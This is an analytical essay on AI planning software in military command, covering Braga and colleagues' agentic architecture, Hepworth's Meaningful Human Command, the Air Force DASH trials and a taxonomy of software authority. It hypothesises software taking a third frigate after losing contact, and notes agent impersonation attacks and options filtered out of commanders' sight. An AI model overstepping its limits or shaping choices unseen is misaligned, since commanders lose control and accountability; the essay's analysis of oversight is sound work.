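A course of action can be very detailed. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) gives the example of a timetable for a ground battle, with the enemy's expected moves in one row and the tasks of friendly brigades and drones in others. One entry diverts two drones to watch a place where the commander will face a decision. A plan can therefore reassign forces before anyone knows whether the change will be necessary.

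Forces are committed only when someone orders them to act, and approval in step 6 does not always lead to such an order. The same basic steps apply to long campaigns, sudden crises and contingency plans (NDU Press, 2017), and a commander may approve a contingency plan that nobody ever uses.

Planning also continues after the first order. *Joint planning*, a set of course notes, stresses that planners often return to earlier steps and that a commander can change an existing order with a short follow-up called a fragmentary order. In the strait, a fragmentary order might send one of the two frigates back to its convoy.

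Step 5 gives software more influence than it may seem to. *Functional Categories of Support to Operations in Military Information Systems* (2010), an older list of functions, separates setting the criteria from assessing the options and reserves the final decision for a human. If the criteria give more weight to safe shipping than to destroyed launchers, the escort plan will probably rank first. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change which plan ranks first without altering any of the plans.

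### Permissions by level of command in a Brazilian proposal

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a planning system for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A coordinating AI agent would divide a request into smaller tasks and pass them to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. The agents' permissions depend on the type of use:

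| Use | Data the agents can see | What they may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Logistics, finance and maintenance | Search and combine data fairly freely, and write reports | People; no automated action directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Intelligence summaries and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios | General officers and the defence ministry |
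| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre | Propose courses of action | The operational commander |
| Tactical | Live sensor data from one platform or unit | Give alerts and suggestions | People with direct control of any effect on weapons |

The scheme passes Test 1, which concerns unarmed systems that direct forces, because it was designed for headquarters software. It also does well on Test 2, which compares the drone's strike with the software's frigate order when the same officer must approve both. It classes the strike as tactical and the order as operational. But it would also class an order to the entire fleet as operational, so it does not distinguish between larger and smaller decisions within a level.

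The four permissions differ less than their names suggest. The main differences are what data the agents can see and who decides. None lets an agent commit forces, and a human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems.

Even the administrative level can affect an operation. If an agent wrongly reported that a frigate was unfit for sea, planners might discard the best plan for the strait, even if they never asked an agent for military advice.

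Braga and colleagues warn that AI agents become less reliable over long tasks because early mistakes affect later steps. They also cite tests in which attacks on groups of agents succeeded up to 100 percent of the time where safeguards were inadequate. In one such attack, a hostile program impersonates a trusted agent. They therefore want every instruction to be traceable to an authenticated source in the chain of command, and they want regular checks that agents are still pursuing the authorised objective. Their proposal is a concept that they have not yet tested on a prototype.

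### Meaningful Human Command

Campaigners who call for "meaningful human control" of weapons generally want a person to be able to oversee a system and intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this describes an operator's relationship to a device better than a commander's relationship to subordinates. Constant supervision also needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam, and it sacrifices much of the speed that makes autonomous systems useful.

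Their alternative is based on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. It works roughly as follows:

1. The commander states the purpose of the mission, the desired result and the limits on risk, in a form the machine can process.
2. The commander specifies when the machine must report back or ask for a decision.
3. The machine chooses how to carry out the mission within those limits.
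4. If necessary, it divides the mission into parts and delegates them to other machines.
5. The commander monitors progress and remains accountable for the outcome.

Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders specify in advance what a system may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care. The 2026 version relies less on a list of permitted actions and more on the machine's interpretation of what the commander wants.

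Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly hidden one, telling the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to send a notification with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down without asking, because this adds only 2 to 3 percent to the journey time.

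Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success, comparable to the initiative an officer would expect from a human subordinate.

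The story also shows a difficulty with the model. The commander did not say what the vehicle should do if it could not reach him or her, so the machine had to decide whether saving the soldier mattered more than the limit. That seems reasonable for a 7 percent detour. It would be much less reasonable for the software in decision A, after losing contact with headquarters, to decide that protecting shipping mattered more than its limits and take a third frigate from another convoy. To prevent this, a commander would have to specify which limits the machine may exceed when communications fail and which it must never exceed.

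Hepworth and colleagues use the vignette to reassess six principles of mission command. In 2020, Bunker gave a mixed answer on whether four of them, including commander's intent and disciplined initiative, could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes to all four, with some qualifications, but agree with Bunker that mutual trust is impossible because a machine cannot trust its commander. Advances in AI since Bunker's study make their answer more plausible, but the vignette is weak evidence for it because the researchers wrote the story so that the vehicle understands its orders.

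The model's main contribution is to describe delegation through several layers of command, including machines that assign work to other machines. It is meant for all military AI, so it passes Test 1. It only partly passes Test 2, because a commander could have the same relationship with one vehicle or with a fleet. The written statement of intent would show the difference, but the model has no grades for it.

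### The US Air Force's decision functions

The US Air Force's 2022 Transformational Model for Decision Advantage divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The decisions fall into four areas: command, planning, analysis and battle management. A later Air Force solicitation posted by FedOps (2026) mentions only command, planning and battle management. Battle management has 13 functions, and a speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024) counted 12 for planning.

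Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, says in an official article that it helps engineers identify which tasks suit machines and which need people. The article, Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, describes machines taking on some decision-making roles while people keep decisions that require moral judgment.

The Air Force has concentrated on three battle-management functions, each of which uses the result of the one before:

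- "Perceive actionable entity" works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something in the battlespace. The action could be a rescue or a resupply as well as an attack.
- "Match effectors" ranks the weapons or other means available for the chosen action.
- "Generate battle courses of action" adds the supporting units and the sequence of events. Air Force text reproduced by BidNet Direct specifies that the result should also show where every participant ends up afterwards.

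For a launcher in the strait, the first function might recommend a strike, and the second might choose a particular aircraft. The third could add a tanker to refuel it, another aircraft to jam radars and a drone to check the result.

A "course of action" in this model is usually much smaller than one in joint planning because it supports a single action, not a whole operation. But as with software like Maven, a plan to strike one launcher can take units such as the tanker away from protecting a convoy.

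The Air Force model passes Test 1 because it classifies decisions and does not require a weapon. It partly passes Test 2. The drone's strike belongs to battle management, while the frigate order would presumably belong to planning or command if it set a new objective. But if the software moved the frigates during an operation already under way, both decisions might count as battle management.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

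The Air Force tests software for these functions in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Over about two weeks, programmers from companies and the military build tools for battle managers and revise them with the operators' help. The main sources are official articles, several by an Air Force public affairs writer, that report initial results and give few details about the scoring.

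In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without the new tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Average decision time fell sevenfold, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Everyone apparently did the unaided run first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not most of it.

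The second sprint, in July, compared crews with and without software that matched weapons to targets, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The third, in September, added British operators and tested courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) gives its results. A larger test, MASH, combined tools for all three functions in May 2026 (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026).

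| Test | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1: possible actions | Decisions seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2: matching weapons | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Software errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 3: courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | No figure given | 97 percent viable for the best software, 48 percent for people |
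| MASH: all three | One captain's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure given | No error rate given |

Estimates of the software's speed advantage in DASH 2 range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the tests, said the software was 16 times as fast, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Bob Claude, who has also led that team, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast per set of options and, by the calculation in Breaking Defense (2025), 400 times as fast per option. None of these figures includes the time a commander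 would need to read the options properly.

Claude also said the software's plans were not always fully viable. Breaking Defense reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. This is compatible with the official finding that people and software made errors at similar rates, but a commander may find it harder to notice the wrong sensor in a complete plan than an obviously impossible route.

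Producing more options can make ranking them more important. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Operators could not compare 300 options in a fast-moving battle, so they would depend on the software to put the best ones first. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and at that rate a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid options. Ohlund said that a single correction to the company's algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

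The DASH 3 result is the most impressive, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for all seven teams' tools. The computer simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused some of the earlier errors, so human operators had to simulate its effects by hand. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

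A lack of training may help explain the low human score. In DASH 2, battle managers had to consider ships, satellites and cyber operations as well as aircraft, and one told DefenseScoop about lacking the training to use other services' equipment fully. If the same was true in DASH 3, the software may have been making up for that gap. That would still be useful, but a fairer test of planning ability would include experts from each service on the human team.

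A fairer test would also hide the source of each plan from the judges. It is unclear from the official accounts whether the DASH judges knew which plans came from software. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* described this kind of test years earlier, as a "Turing-test-like" validation of planning software.

The Air Force held another sprint in July 2026. G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) says it had sought tools for a function called "posture and sustain assets", which sounds closer to directing forces than choosing a weapon does. But a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools for recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy, but quotes Ohlund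 as saying that the tests are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test command better than matching weapons to targets does.

### Language models that draft plans

It is unclear how much these results show about large language models. Ohlund mentioned the risk of using such models without training them on military terms, but the official accounts do not identify which DASH tools contained them, so the 97 percent score may belong to a different kind of software.

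*COA-GPT* (2024), a project sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, shows how a language model can draft plans. Users give the model military knowledge and constraints, then describe the mission. The model produces several courses of action, and users ask for changes in ordinary language until they select a final plan. The model is not retrained for each mission because it works from the information in its instructions.

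More advanced systems may exist in secret. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) report in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that several countries are developing automated planning systems, but that security restrictions make it hard to judge how mature they are. The published tests are therefore a poor guide to the limits of what armed forces can do.

### Four grants of authority

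In the published DASH tests, software proposed plans and people made the final decisions. A commander could let software do more, and four kinds of permission are worth separating:

- Proposing a plan: the software drafts options, and a human can choose, change or reject them.
- Choosing among plans: the software selects one, but a human must still issue the order.
- Issuing orders: the software sends orders that units must follow, without a human approving each one.
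- Reassigning forces during execution: the software changes which units do what after the operation has begun.

Each permission could apply to decisions A, B and C:

| Permission | A: assigning forces to the strait | B: ranking forty targets | C: dividing the search area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Draft plans for using the frigates | Rank the targets and suggest weapons | Work out possible sectors |
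| Choosing | Select a plan for the commander to sign | Settle the final list for an officer to send | Adopt one division of the area |
| Issuing orders | Order the frigates to move | Send the pairings to weapon crews | Send each drone to its sector |
| Reassigning | Recall a frigate when a convoy comes under attack | Move an aircraft to a different target | Redivide the area after losing two drones |

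In the original example, software has none of these permissions in A and only the first in B. The drones in C have all four, but they have little authority over forces because they can only decide where to search. A useful record would therefore state which units each permission covers, for what objective and for how long. The Defense Science Board's mission echelon and its category of autonomy at rest would both include a headquarters program with any of the four permissions, but neither would show which ones it had.

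A commander can grant a later permission without granting the earlier ones. For example, a commander might write the whole plan without software but let a program redirect ships once fighting starts, when there is less time to consult anyone. A program that only transmits an order the commander has already signed does not count as having authority to issue orders.

Reassignment is easy to overlook because a human approved the original plan. Suppose the commander in A approves sending two frigates to the strait, and six hours later the software has moved one to a port and the other to a different convoy. Each change might be sensible, but together they undo the commander's decision. A limit such as "the frigates may move within the strait but may not leave it" would prevent this while letting the software react quickly.

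Another difficulty is that people may not want to follow orders from software. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where a machine gave the directions. According to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents.

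### Whether a proposal can decide the outcome

This classification can be criticized because software that is only allowed to propose plans may still determine the outcome. If it drafts three plans that all take the frigates from the same convoy, the convoy will lose its escorts whichever plan the commander chooses. The commander may never learn of a fourth plan that used minehunters and aircraft instead. Rovira's experiments add to this concern, since people made worse decisions when a ranked list was wrong. So does the large number of options in DASH 2, which leaves most of the sorting to the software.

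Human staff have always had this kind of influence. Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who has no authority to launch a cyber operation but prepares the options for a general. He says the aim is to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". The comparison is fair for formal authority, but a general can ask a staff officer why an option is missing and can get a second opinion from someone with different experience. If every headquarters uses the same planning software, they may all overlook the same option.

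Zall's description of the finished system strengthens the objection. He told DefenseScoop that the software services would work "behind the glass", mostly out of the operators' sight, and offer options that counteract human biases. Operators who cannot see which service removed an option will struggle to tell whether the removal corrected a bias or introduced a new one.

One reply is to record legal authority and influence separately. The record of authority would name the person who could approve, change or refuse the order. Keeping it separate matters for accountability, since a commander who signs a bad order should remain responsible for it even if software drafted it. The record of influence would show which options the software discarded, which criteria it used and how much the commander changed.

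The software's influence is harder to measure. Braga and colleagues suggest that a future trial record how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations. But a low override rate could mean either that the plans are good or that people have stopped checking them. An armed force could learn more by occasionally asking a separate staff to plan the same operation without the software. If that staff regularly found good options that the software had left out, the commander would have a reason to restrict the software's role, even though it had only been allowed to propose plans.
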